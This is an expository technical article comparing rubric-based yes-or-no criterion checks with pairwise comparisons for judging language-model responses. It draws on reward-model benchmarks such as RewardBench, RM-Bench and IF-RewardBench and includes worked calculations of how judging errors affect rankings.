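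The instruction-following part of *RewardBench 2* uses code differently. Its 160 prompts are real user requests, each with one added constraint, such as answering without the letter "u". A script finds one response that obeys the constraint and three that don't, and the developers check by hand that obeying it did not make the response worse in other ways. Wen and colleagues point out that even when a constraint is countable, it can be hard for a script to find the part of the response it applies to, for example when a prompt asks for ten titles of at most eight words each.

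Another method is to ask people which response they prefer. The second part of PPE has 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models. Frick and colleagues chose crowd votes over expert annotators to reflect ordinary use. They exclude ties when they compute accuracy, which makes the test easier by removing the closest calls. The set includes 4,583 instruction-following prompts, but people vote on the whole response, so the one they prefer may not meet more of the prompt's constraints. An expert's direct preference would have the same limitation. It is also unrealistic to expect 100% accuracy on such labels. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, put the ceiling for earlier preference test sets at 60% to 70%, because annotators disagree.

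Huang and colleagues had legal annotators write a rubric for each question with the help of a reference answer. Fixed rules scored answers with a verifiable result, such as a predicted prison sentence, and a language model scored the rest against the rubric. In each pair, the chosen answer had to outscore the rejected one by at least 10% and rank in the top half of the answers to that question. A person then checked each preference against the rubric, and Huang and colleagues kept the 1,331 pairs where the person agreed.

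The 10% gap removes close calls, and the human check removes pairs on which a careful reader might disagree. Both make the labels more reliable and the test easier. The top-half rule excludes comparisons between a bad answer and a worse one, which a reward model may well have to score during training. The chosen answers are also a third longer than the rejected ones on average, which makes the task easier for judges that favor longer answers. In the pairs of Wen and colleagues, the preferred response is longer in 49.35% of cases, so a judge that always picked the longer one would do no better than chance.

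Wen and colleagues use the Pareto dominance rule. In symbols, with $z_j(y)$ equal to 1 if response $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, $v$ ranks above $u$ only if

$$z_j(v)\ge z_j(u)\ \text{for every } j\quad\text{and}\quad z_j(v)>z_j(u)\ \text{for at least one } j$$

An advantage of this rule is that nobody has to choose weights. If $v$ dominates $u$, it has the higher rubric score under any set of positive weights, because no term in the weighted sum is larger for $u$. If neither response dominates and they differ on some criteria, which one scores higher depends on the weights. The rule therefore keeps exactly the pairs whose order is the same under all positive weights.

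Wen and colleagues collected eight responses per prompt, which makes 28 possible pairs, but kept an average of only 10.86 after filtering. Human review removed some of the others, including pairs in which both responses break the same constraint but the losing one breaks it less severely. The remaining pairs involve no trade-offs, so a judge doesn't have to decide which constraint matters more. They can still be difficult, since two responses may differ on one constraint out of five and the judge has to notice which.

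The two notices from the first section show how much the method matters. Response A is ten words too long, while response B omits the advice about storing water and is impolite.

| Source of the label | What testers drop | Better notice |
|---|---|---|
| Code, all constraints (PPE) | very easy and very hard prompts; pairs that both pass or both fail | no label, since both fail |
| Code, one added constraint (*RewardBench 2*) | prompts without one passing and three failing responses | B, if the constraint is the word limit |
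| Direct preference (PPE) | votes for a tie | probably A |
| Rubric score, checked by a person (Huang and colleagues) | gaps under 10%; weak chosen answers; pairs on which the person disagrees | A, by 0.8 to 0.6 |
| Pareto dominance (Wen and colleagues) | trade-offs; equal results; ambiguous pairs | no label |

The table assumes that a script could check all five constraints, but a script can't check politeness. The hand check in *RewardBench 2* would probably remove the pair too, because B meets the word limit by leaving out useful content.

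### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

RewardBench, from March 2024, was the first widely used test set for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, in four sections: chat (358), harder chat (456), safety (740) and reasoning (1,431). In the safety section, the chosen response refuses a dangerous request or answers a harmless one that sounds dangerous. In the reasoning section, most pairs consist of correct code and a buggy version. Lambert and colleagues averaged the section scores into one overall score, which also included older preference test sets at half weight. The best model at the time scored 89.0%.

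Many of its chat pairs compare a strong language model with a much weaker one, such as GPT-4 Turbo with the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. Liu and colleagues object that a reward model can pass such a test by recognizing the strong model's style. The harder chat section is less open to this criticism because some of its rejected responses are well written but answer a slightly different prompt.

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench to separate content from style. It has 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, math and code. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the responses, including the wrong ones. For chat, the researchers got GPT-4o to insert factual errors, which people then verified. For math and code, they sampled repeatedly until they had a correct and an incorrect response. GPT-4o also rewrote each response so that it came in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings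 and lists.

Pairing each of three chosen versions with each of three rejected versions gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "normal" comparisons, both responses have the same style. In the three "easy" ones, the chosen response has the more elaborate style, and in the three "hard" ones the rejected response does. A judge that always preferred the more elaborate style and guessed when the styles matched would score 100% on easy, 50% on normal and 0% on hard comparisons. Its average would be 50%, the same as for random guessing, so testers can learn more from the three separate scores than from the average.

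*RewardBench 2*, from June 2025, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are previously unpublished requests from real users, which makes it less likely that a model was trained on them. Each domain has its own source of labels. For factuality, two language models assessed which responses were accurate, and the developers discarded the cases where the two disagreed, about 30% of the total. For math, the developers took the majority answer as correct and then verified every case by hand. In the "focus" domain, a language model altered the user's prompt, and the rejected responses answer the altered version.

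The final score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so each of the 160 instruction-following prompts counts about three times as much as each of the 495 focus prompts. Leading models score about 20 points lower here than on RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from having four candidates instead of two, rather than from harder material.

The ties domain has 102 questions with many equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow," a case that ordinary pairs leave out. The score combines two tests. Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones. A reward model that gives "red" 3.0, "violet" 2.1 and "brown" 1.8 passes the first test but fails the second, because the two correct answers are 0.9 apart and "brown" is only 0.3 below "violet." Training on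 these scores would push a language model to prefer "red" over "violet" more strongly than "violet" over "brown," which is wrong.

### Current scores and saturation

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses five test sets, including *RewardBench 2*, PPE and RM-Bench, while *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) still uses the original RewardBench. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defines a test as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores have reached a practical ceiling.

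RewardBench is close to that point. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores 95.1% on it, which leaves few errors to find. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general language model, written judging instructions for each domain, which they had developed on 100 sample cases. With these instructions, the model reached 93.75%. On the remaining cases, it scored 99.0% in reasoning and 87.6% in harder chat.

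Scores on RM-Bench are nearly as high. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar model, scores 91.9% on easy comparisons, 85.7% on normal ones and 70.1% on hard ones, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026). *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 92.8% for a related model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. To reach that average, the model must have scored at least 78% on hard comparisons, even if it scored perfectly on the other two levels.

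On *RewardBench 2*, the same Llama-based model led in 2025 with 84.1%, and the judge in *Skill-RM* scored 85.0% in June 2026. The standard error for a score of 85% on 1,865 prompts is roughly 0.8 points, so this 0.9-point difference may be noise. Yue and colleagues report 86.8%, but they left out the ties domain and tested only on cases they had not used to develop their instructions.

The leading models may thus be hard to tell apart, but they still have room to improve in some domains. In 2025 the best score on instruction following was 66.3%. Wen and colleagues later measured 79.4% for Gemini 3 Flash on this part and called the test nearly saturated. That seems premature, since in about one case in five the judge still picks a response that breaks the constraint.

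Claude Opus 4.7 scores highest on the legal pairs, at 86.85%. When Huang and colleagues had people relabel a small sample without seeing the earlier verdicts, two people agreed in 79.2% of cases, or 83.9% without ties. Claude's score is above both rates, but it apparently hasn't reached the limit of the labels, because it scored 91.8% when it also received the reference answer. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.85% on the legal pairs, compared with 84.1% on *RewardBench 2* and 92.8% on RM-Bench.

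## Can one format's verdicts be worked out from the other's?

Criterion checks on two responses also settle which one ranks higher. Xie and colleagues give the rule: apply the same rubric to both, compute the two rubric scores, and prefer the response with the higher score, or call a tie if the scores are equal. Subtracting one score from the other shows what decides the outcome:

$$R(q,y_A)-R(q,y_B)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,[z_j(q,y_A)-z_j(q,y_B)]}{\sum_j w_j}$$

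A criterion that both responses meet, or that both fail, adds nothing to the sum. Three criteria count for the two water notices. Only B meets the word limit, while only A gives the advice about storing water and has a polite tone.

Check results can't be worked out from a preference. With five equally weighted criteria, each response has 32 possible sets of results, so the pair has 1,024. The scores tie in 252 of these and A scores higher in 386, so the verdict "A" leaves 386 possibilities. Further comparisons don't solve the problem, because three notices that meet five, four and three criteria rank in the same order as three that meet two, one and none. The exception is a pair that differs on a single known criterion. If someone trims a notice and changes only its length, a rubric-based preference for the trimmed version shows that it meets the word limit and the original doesn't.

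### What the conversion depends on

The weights have to be fixed in advance, because A beats B only if the advice and the polite tone together weigh more than the word limit. If every other criterion has a weight of 1, A wins when the word limit has a weight of 1 and loses when it has a weight of 3, as in the first section. At a weight of 2, they tie at 4/6.

Weighting all criteria equally is also a choice, and sometimes a bad one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the example of two responses to a question about the capital of France. One correctly answers Paris, but the other scores higher because it has a heading and a friendly closing, even though its answer is wrong. If the rubric had just those three criteria, correctness would need more than twice the weight of each of the others for the correct response to win. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*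 (2026) proposes measuring this kind of fault by the largest share of the score that a response can get while failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. With these three criteria weighted equally, that share is two thirds.

It is less clear how much weights matter in practice. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, changed how they were weighted and combined, and found no consistent improvement. This is compatible with the France example, because positive weights can't change the order of a pair in which one response Pareto-dominates the other. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared equal weights with the official ones in PointRubric, Xie and colleagues' test set, which gives hard criteria a weight of 3. The official weights lowered the share of correctly ranked groups of responses in four of ten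 settings and left it unchanged in two. But the "correct" ranking was based on the number of criteria each response met, so the test favored equal weights.

Both responses also need the same rubric, and another rubric for the same prompt may order them differently. In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave one judge the same eight responses to each of 700 questions and varied only the rubric. Rubrics from their best rubric-writing model ordered 60.9% of pairs the same way as an expert's rubric, compared with 58.0% for GPT-5.2's rubrics. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tests the same sensitivity within a single rubric by splitting its criteria into random halves and comparing the orders they produce. With the verdicts unchanged, the two orders agreed more on all four datasets when the reward used properties of each criterion estimated from data than when it used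 the assigned points.

Finally, the rubric must cover what matters to whoever supplied the preference. *CriterAlign* tested a pipeline that scored each piece of code separately. Replacing equal weights with ones chosen by a language model raised the share of human preferences the pipeline predicted only from 47.5% to 49.6%. Replacing the weighted sum with a final pairwise judge raised it to 50.3%. The separate results had apparently lost something people cared about that reweighting couldn't recover.

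### How errors in the checks carry over

The checks so far have been correct. Suppose instead that the judge is right on 90% of checks and that its errors are independent. Response A meets all five equally weighted criteria, and B meets four.

On the criterion that only A meets, the judge credits A alone if both checks are right, which happens 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If one check is wrong, both responses get the same mark (18%). If both are wrong, the judge credits B alone (1%).

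The other four criteria should make no difference, but an error on only one of the two responses creates a false lead. Each criterion favors A 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1), favors B 9% and is neutral 82%. Together, the four cancel out in 51.8% of cases. A leads by one criterion in 20.6% of cases and by two or more in 3.5%, and the same percentages apply to B.

A therefore finishes ahead if the judge credits it on the deciding criterion and the other four don't favor B (0.81 × 0.759 = 61.5%), or in a few less likely ways:

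| Deciding criterion | Probability | A ahead | Tie | B ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge credits A alone | 81% | 61.5% | 16.7% | 2.9% |
| Judge marks both the same | 18% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 4.3% |
| Judge credits B alone | 1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Total | 100% | 65.8% | 26.2% | 8.0% |

A judge with 90% accuracy on checks therefore orders this pair correctly 66% of the time, ties it 26% of the time and reverses it 8% of the time. If ties get half credit, its pairwise accuracy is 79%. To order the pair correctly 90% of the time, it would need about 98% accuracy on checks.

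The result depends heavily on the pair. If B meets only two criteria, the same judge orders the pair correctly 97% of the time. If the rubric has ten criteria and A meets all of them while B meets nine, the figure falls to 60% and reversals rise to 16%, because the judge can now wrongly score A and B differently on any of the nine criteria they both meet.

Wide score gaps between paired responses probably explain why Xie and colleagues found better agreement on pairs than on checks. When they audited GPT-4o's labels in PointRubric, the human annotator agreed with 90.9% of the checks, counted by weight, and with the order of 48 out of 50 pairs. The pairs came from a test set that includes deliberately good and deliberately poor responses, and they chose only pairs that GPT-4o had scored differently. One of the small judges they trained showed a similar difference, with 87.5% on checks and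 92.4% on pairs.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

A judge can also rank every pair correctly while getting most checks wrong. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.45 to each criterion a response meets and 0.05 to each one it fails. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it marks every criterion "not met", so nine of its ten checks on A and B are wrong. But it still ranks A above B, because A averages 0.45 and B averages 0.37. If the criteria have equal weights, a response that meets more of them will always get a higher average.

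This judge is uniformly too strict. A judge that gives only yes-or-no answers can be too, if it wrongly fails the same number of criteria in every response. Suppose three notices are each checked against five criteria. They meet five, four and three of them, but the judge credits them with three, two and one. Six of its fifteen checks are wrong, but it still ranks the notices correctly.

Fan and colleagues show algebraically why such errors cancel. Their judges give a continuous score, based on how much more probable "yes" is than "no". The score of response $i$ on criterion $k$ is

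$$D_{ik}=a_k+\Delta_k Y_{ik}+\varepsilon_{ik}$$

where $Y_{ik}$ is 1 if the response really meets the criterion and 0 if not. The baseline $a_k$ is the average score of responses that fail the criterion, $\Delta_k$ is how much higher the judge scores those that meet it, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is whatever remains. With $K$ equally weighted criteria, the difference between two responses is

$$R_i-R_j=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \Delta_k\,(Y_{ik}-Y_{jk})+\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\varepsilon_{ik}-\varepsilon_{jk})$$

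The baseline has dropped out. Strictness that lowers every score on a criterion by the same amount therefore can't change the order.

Uneven strictness can change the ranking, because $\Delta_k$ acts as a second, hidden weight. A judge that separates good from bad more sharply on the word limit than on tone gives the word limit more influence, even if the rubric weights them equally. Fan and colleagues found that the language model Mistral-7B, acting as the judge, ordered 99.00% of pairs correctly when this unevenness favored the better response, but 86.44% when it favored the worse one. Trying to correct for this by making all the $\Delta_k$ equal reduced the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%. The adjustment divides each score by $\Delta_k$, which magnifies the noise on criteria where the judge separates responses poorly.

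A judge's leniency is harder to cancel out when it can only answer yes or no, because it can't give a better response more than a "yes". In tests by Xie and colleagues, a small generative judge wrongly accepted 33.7% of 4,518 checks and wrongly rejected 4.2%. One criterion required an explanation that fusion in stars releases energy by converting mass, but the judge accepted a response that only named the fusion of hydrogen into helium. A response that included the explanation would also get a "yes", so it would score no higher on that criterion.

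Errors that occur together can therefore make the ranking more or less accurate, depending on what they have in common. In each row below, the judge is right on 90% of checks, and the figures show how often it orders the pair correctly, ties it or reverses it.

| When the judge errs | A meets 5, B meets 4 | A meets 5, B meets 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently on each check | 66% / 26% / 8% | 97% / 3% / under 1% |
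| On both responses at once, for criteria that both meet | 81% / 18% / 1% | 98% / 1% / under 1% |
| On all five checks of a response at once | 90% / 0% / 10% | 90% / 0% / 10% |

If the judge misreads a criterion in the same way for both responses, the errors cancel and the order improves. If it misjudges a whole response, the errors don't average out, so a wide gap between the responses no longer prevents reversals, which rise from 0.4% to 10%. The judge ranks the close pair correctly more often than with independent errors, because fewer responses contain an error, but it also reverses that pair more often.

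*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a general upper bound on the chance that a rubric-based verdict is wrong:

$$P(\text{wrong})\le \exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{2V}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the expected lead of the better response and $V$ is the variance of the noise in the weighted sum. Each added criterion that favors the better response lowers the bound if the noise is independent. If all the noise moves together, $V$ grows as fast as $\Delta^2$, so the bound may be no lower with twenty criteria than with five.

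*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured both kinds of shared error in 12 language models that scored essays. The models used rating scales, not criterion checks, so the errors may differ in size for yes-or-no answers. Differences in overall severity between judges accounted for 16.7% of the variation in scores. These differences cancel if the same judge scores both responses, but not if different judges do. The study also found a halo effect, where a judge that rated an essay too high on one trait tended to do so on others. The correlation between these errors averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. For human raters, it was close to zero on one set of essays and 0.26 on another.

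### Which errors each score detects

A judge can do well in either format and much worse in the other. The judge with independent errors gets 90% of checks right but only 66% of close pairs, and the strict judge gets only 10% of checks right but ranks every pair correctly.

Criterion checks detect errors that affect all responses alike, and they show which criteria cause them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that marked 10.4% of missing elements as present but only 0.1% of present elements as missing. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite. This leniency might barely affect pairwise accuracy, but it still matters if a response has to reach a fixed score to pass.

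Pairwise rankings detect errors that favor one response over another. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) separated these errors from general leniency on HealthBench. It measured how far each judge deviated on average from a majority vote of five judges, then subtracted that average. GPT-5 still scored its own responses about 4 points too high out of 100. A single accuracy figure for all criterion checks would not show whether the errors favored one model's responses, but testers could find out by breaking the results down by model.

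A judge with a serious fault can score well on both measures if most responses are good. Pombal and colleagues also tested judges on IFEval, where only about 10% of the criteria are unmet. Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 96% of the unmet criteria in its own responses and those of unrelated models. It was still right on 89% of all checks, and on 83% of pairs when they converted its checks into preferences. The pair score counts a tie as correct if the true scores are also equal, and a judge that passes nearly everything calls nearly every pair a tie. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly passed only 39% of unmet criteria, but it scored lower on both measures, with 81% and 75%, because it also rejected many criteria that the responses met. Balanced accuracy would rank Claude Haiku 4.5 higher, at roughly 0.72, while Gemma's 0.51 is about the same as guessing.

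## How do the same judges fare in both formats?

To learn whether real judges do better in one format than the other, testers must give each judge the same responses in both. Wen and colleagues did this for instruction following with IF-RewardBench.

### One set of responses, checked and compared

Of the 842 prompts in IF-RewardBench, 393 are single requests, 202 come in the middle of a conversation and 247 include a system prompt. Sixteen language models wrote the 6,011 responses. Where students supplied the labels, two of them marked each response, and an inspector reviewed every disagreement and about a third of the other cases. The students initially agreed 92% of the time (kappa 0.67). In the final labels, 74.6% of constraints are "met". One response is preferred to another if it Pareto-dominates it on these labels.

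The 22 judges are 14 general language models and 8 dedicated reward models. In the first task, the judge sees the prompt, one response and a checklist of constraints, and marks the whole list in one call. The resulting rubric scores rank the responses. In the second task, the judge picks the response that follows the instructions better from every possible pair. Wen and colleagues use Kendall's tau-b to compare the rankings from both tasks with the same labeled preferences.

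| Judge | F1 on "met" | F1 on "not met" | Tau-b, criterion checks | Tau-b, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
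| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | 0.133 |

All twelve general models that did both tasks ranked the responses better with criterion checks than with pairwise comparisons, even though the comparisons used more computation. Checking seven responses takes seven calls, while comparing every pair takes 21. The models might have done even better on the checks with one constraint per call, the method that Pan and colleagues found more accurate.

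The human figure comes from a separate group who followed the same procedure of double marking and inspection, so it measures a small team rather than one person. People did only the criterion checks, so their accuracy at ranking these responses by direct comparison is unknown.

The best dedicated reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored only 0.133, equivalent to ordering about 57% of pairs correctly, though it does well on RM-Bench and *RewardBench 2*. Dedicated reward models that write out their reasoning did no better. Of these, RRM-32B scored highest, at 0.072.

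### Judges miss unmet constraints

The judges in the table have similar F1 scores on "met". A judge that marked everything "met" would score about 0.85 on that measure, slightly more than Llama-3.3-70B. The judges' F1 scores on "not met" differ much more, from 0.744 for people to 0.335 for Llama.

Missed violations directly make the ranking less accurate, because a judge that overlooks the only constraint on which two responses differ will score them as a tie.

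Wen and colleagues correlated the judges' marks with the labels for each kind of constraint. Judges did best on numbers and format, such as a word limit or a bulleted list. They did worst on style and on "situation" constraints, which require the model to play a role or write from within a scenario, for example as Churchill near the end of the Second World War. Judges also fell furthest behind people on these constraints. Wen and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no answer may suit such constraints poorly.

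Constraints were also harder for judges to check when a prompt combined them in a sequence of tasks, each with its own requirements, or in a condition such as "describe the painting in English if it shows an animal, and otherwise in Chinese". To check a condition, a judge must first work out which branch applies. Responses from stronger language models were harder to rank, probably because they are better and more alike.

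Reasoning before answering helped in both formats, but it helped GLM-4.6 much more on criterion checks. With its reasoning mode switched off, GLM-4.6's score fell from 0.422 to 0.284 on checks and from 0.270 to 0.253 on comparisons, so most of the gap between the two formats disappeared. Qwen3-32B kept nearly all of its advantage on checks without reasoning. A majority vote over five runs raised GLM-4.6 to 0.484 on checks and 0.302 on comparisons.

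### What the checklist adds

These results don't show that yes-or-no checks are better than comparisons, because the judges saw the checklist only when they did the checks.

The results by prompt type give some idea of how much the checklist contributes. Each cell shows tau-b from criterion checks, then from comparisons.

| Judge | Single request | Mid-conversation | With a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
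| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.561 / 0.589 | 0.599 / 0.460 | 0.555 / 0.489 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.523 / 0.521 | 0.510 / 0.438 | 0.523 / 0.410 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.359 / 0.397 | 0.412 / 0.257 | 0.415 / 0.208 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.429 / 0.359 | 0.428 / 0.263 | 0.409 / 0.189 |

On single requests, where all the constraints are in one message, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better by comparing, and GPT-5-mini did equally well both ways. GLM-4.6 and the weaker judges still did better with the checklist. The large gaps appear in the other two columns. In a long conversation, only some of the earlier constraints still apply. The annotators had already worked out which ones when they corrected the checklists, so a judge using a checklist didn't have to.

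With system prompts, much of the gap comes from cases where the system prompt conflicts with the user's request. In one example, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks, while the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The labels give priority to the system prompt, and the checklist contains only its requirements. About 50 of the 247 system prompts come from a source full of such conflicts. On these, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a tau-b of −0.474 in the comparison task and GLM-4.6 had −0.568, so both usually preferred the response that obeyed the user.

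Wen and colleagues treat this as a failure to recognize which instruction takes priority. The wording of the task may also have contributed, because judges were asked which assistant "follows the user's instructions better" and were not told that system prompts come first. If every prompt counts equally, leaving out these 50 prompts would raise both models' comparison scores on system prompts to about 0.38, close to the roughly 0.41 they reached through checks on the full set.

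The checklist has another advantage because the labels were made from it. A judge that applies it faithfully will reproduce the labeled order, while a judge with a sensible but different reading of the prompt will not. The result also depends on how the ranking is used. In a separate best-of-8 test, eight of the twelve judges picked slightly better responses by comparing them than by checking them against criteria.

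### Research plans: good comparisons, strict checks

A study of research plans appears to favor the opposite format, but it too changed more than the format. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen3-30B to plan machine learning research. Another language model had extracted the research goals from published papers and written ten rubric items for each goal. For each of 100 goals, three experts compared a plan the model wrote before training with one it wrote afterward. They also marked whether each plan satisfied each rubric item.

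Three language models did the same judging as the experts. The table compares their judgments with those of the expert majority, and its figures for rubric items cover the plans written after training.

| Judge | Agreement on the better plan | Kappa on the better plan | Satisfied items recognized | Unsatisfied items recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 | 29% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 | 46% | 89% |
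| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 0.08 | 34% | 96% |

The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their verdicts, so a judge that always picked that plan would also have agreed with them often. This makes the best agreement on preferences less impressive. Kappa corrects for the experts' lean toward one plan, and by that measure GPT-5-Thinking did better than such a judge. The sample is small, and each of the top two agreement figures has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the difference between those two judges may be noise.

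On rubric items, the judges agreed with the experts only 40% to 53% of the time. The experts marked roughly 84% of these items as satisfied, so a judge that always answered "satisfied" would have agreed with them far more often. The judges recognized nearly all the unsatisfied items but also marked most of the satisfied ones as unsatisfied, which is the reverse of the error pattern in IF-RewardBench.

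Much of this strictness comes from the instructions. Goel and colleagues told the judges to count an item as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines. These required, among other things, specific detail, a well-justified rationale and no unnecessary cost. The experts tended to accept an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The low agreement therefore reflects a difference in standards as well as any mistakes by the judges, so it can't show that yes-or-no questions are inherently harder for them.

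The order of the judges is more informative, since all three had the same strict instructions. Averaging the two recalls in the table gives balanced accuracies of 67% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 62% for GPT-5-Thinking. GPT-5-Thinking best matched the experts' preferences but was the worst of the three at matching their verdicts on single items.

Claude Sonnet 4's rubric scores and direct comparisons also differed on how much the training helped. Goel and colleagues used its rubric scores on a separate set of goals to decide when to stop training, and those scores had risen by then. But when it compared plans directly on the full machine learning test set, it chose the trained model's plan only 51.8% of the time. Its rubric scores were closer to the experts' view of the training.

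### Changing the rubric and the format separately

To separate the effect of the format from that of the rubric, a study must have judges assess both single responses and pairs, each with and without the rubric. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) did this with conversations in 47 language varieties. It asked whether a response reads as if a native speaker had written it. One prompt asks how to politely request a second helping at a friend's family gathering in a particular country.

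This study uses overall scores, not criterion checks. The judge grades one quality, such as fluency or local tone, from 1 to 5, using a rubric that describes each grade. In the pairwise condition, the judge sees both responses but still grades each one. Whitehouse and colleagues infer the judge's preference from the two grades and count a win, loss or tie as correct if it matches the result from the human grades. The table gives averages for eight judges on 1,766 pairs.

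| Measure | Rubric | One response at a time | Both responses together | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy | no | 39.1% | 55.8% | 16.7 points |
| Preference accuracy | yes | 41.5% | 56.8% | 15.3 points |
| Macro-F1 on the five grades | no | 22.3% | 35.2% | 13.0 points |
| Macro-F1 on the five grades | yes | 26.5% | 35.9% | 9.4 points |

The rubric helped judges more when they saw a single response, but it closed little of the gap in preference accuracy. Seeing a second response improved both the grades and the order. Each response seems to give the judge a reference point for grading the other.

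Graded examples were a poor substitute for comparing two responses directly. When Whitehouse and colleagues gave the single-response judges three graded examples, macro-F1 rose by about 4 points on average, but preference accuracy rose by only 0.2. The judges may have learned how to use the scale without getting better at telling two similar responses apart.

A training experiment separates these abilities more clearly. Whitehouse and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small judge, Qwen3-4B, rewarding it for each exactly correct grade. Adding half credit for grades that were off by one barely changed macro-F1 (37.1% to 37.3%) but lowered preference accuracy from 58.3% to 51.5%. One likely reason is that half credit encourages safe middle grades, which produce more ties. When they replaced the half credit with a bonus for getting the order right, preference accuracy rose to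 60.5% and macro-F1 was again 37.1%.

The human labels may exaggerate the benefit of pairs. The annotators also saw both responses before grading them, so their grades probably reflect the same kind of comparison. The gap between the formats might have been smaller if the annotators had seen one response at a time.

### Yes-or-no checks against comparisons with the same rubric

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question because one of its conditions uses real criterion checks. Its test set has 654 pairs of web pages that language models built for requests such as "build a book review page". Two experts used the running pages and judged which was better or called a tie.

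For each request, the experts had a rubric written by a language model, with about 30 yes-or-no requirements on average. Rubrics made people more consistent, mainly in how they judged ties. In trials on small samples, two annotators agreed on 65.0% of pairs without a rubric and 92.0% with a human-written one. With ties left out, agreement rose only from 91.3% to 95.5%.

The judges saw the code and, if they could process images, a screenshot. In one condition they rated 13 general qualities, such as visual consistency and error handling, from 1 to 5. In the other they used the rubric for that request. When judging a single page, they marked each requirement as passed or failed, and a weighted total decided the preference. When comparing two pages, they said which was better on each requirement or called it a tie.

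Eight judges worked under all four conditions. On the 545 pairs that the experts had not called ties, their average agreement with the experts was as follows:

| Criteria | One page at a time | Both pages together | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 ratings from 1 to 5 | 64.4% | 79.0% | 14.7 points |
| About 30 yes-or-no requirements | 74.1% | 79.4% | 5.3 points |

The rubric improved the judges' results by almost 10 points on single pages and by less than half a point on pairs, which reduced the advantage of comparison by nearly two thirds. All eight judges still did better with pairs, although for Qwen3-235B the difference was only 0.6 points.

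Criteria seem to make little difference when a judge can compare two pages. On all 654 pairs, GPT-4.1 matched the experts 68.7% of the time when it named the better page and 70.3% when it compared the pages on the 13 qualities. People who compared the pages directly matched the experts 84.6% of the time, so the judges fell short of the human level in both formats.

The remaining 5 points may come from differences of degree, such as when both pages have a working search box but one is much better. Only a pairwise judge can give credit for that. The experts were also instructed to state a preference whenever there was an important and noticeable difference in quality, which made differences of degree more likely to count.

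Errors in the checks are another possible cause. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 502 checks of whether a web page feature worked, and compared its answers with those of people who had tried the feature. The judge saw only the code and was right 75.1% of the time. Its precision and recall imply that it passed about 43% of the features that didn't work. It could find code for a feature but couldn't run it. Judges also made the opposite error by reading requirements too literally. One rejected a page because a row of rating stars was labeled "Presentation" where the rubric said "Demonstration", even though the judge's instructions allowed equivalent features.

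Different judges also agreed more often when they compared pairs of pages, usually more than 75% of the time, than when they rated single pages on the 13 qualities, where they agreed 50% to 65% of the time. Shared errors could explain some of that agreement, but pairwise results appear to depend less on which model is the judge.

### How much of each advantage remains

With the same rubric in both formats, pairwise comparison predicts human preferences better, but its lead ranges from about 5 points on web pages to 15 in *MENLO*. The kind of rubric probably explains part of the difference. *MENLO* gave judges a description of each grade, but they still had to combine everything into one number. In the web-page study, Li and colleagues split the task into small yes-or-no questions about a particular request. Because they changed both the answer format and the specificity of the criteria, their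 experiment can't show which helped more.

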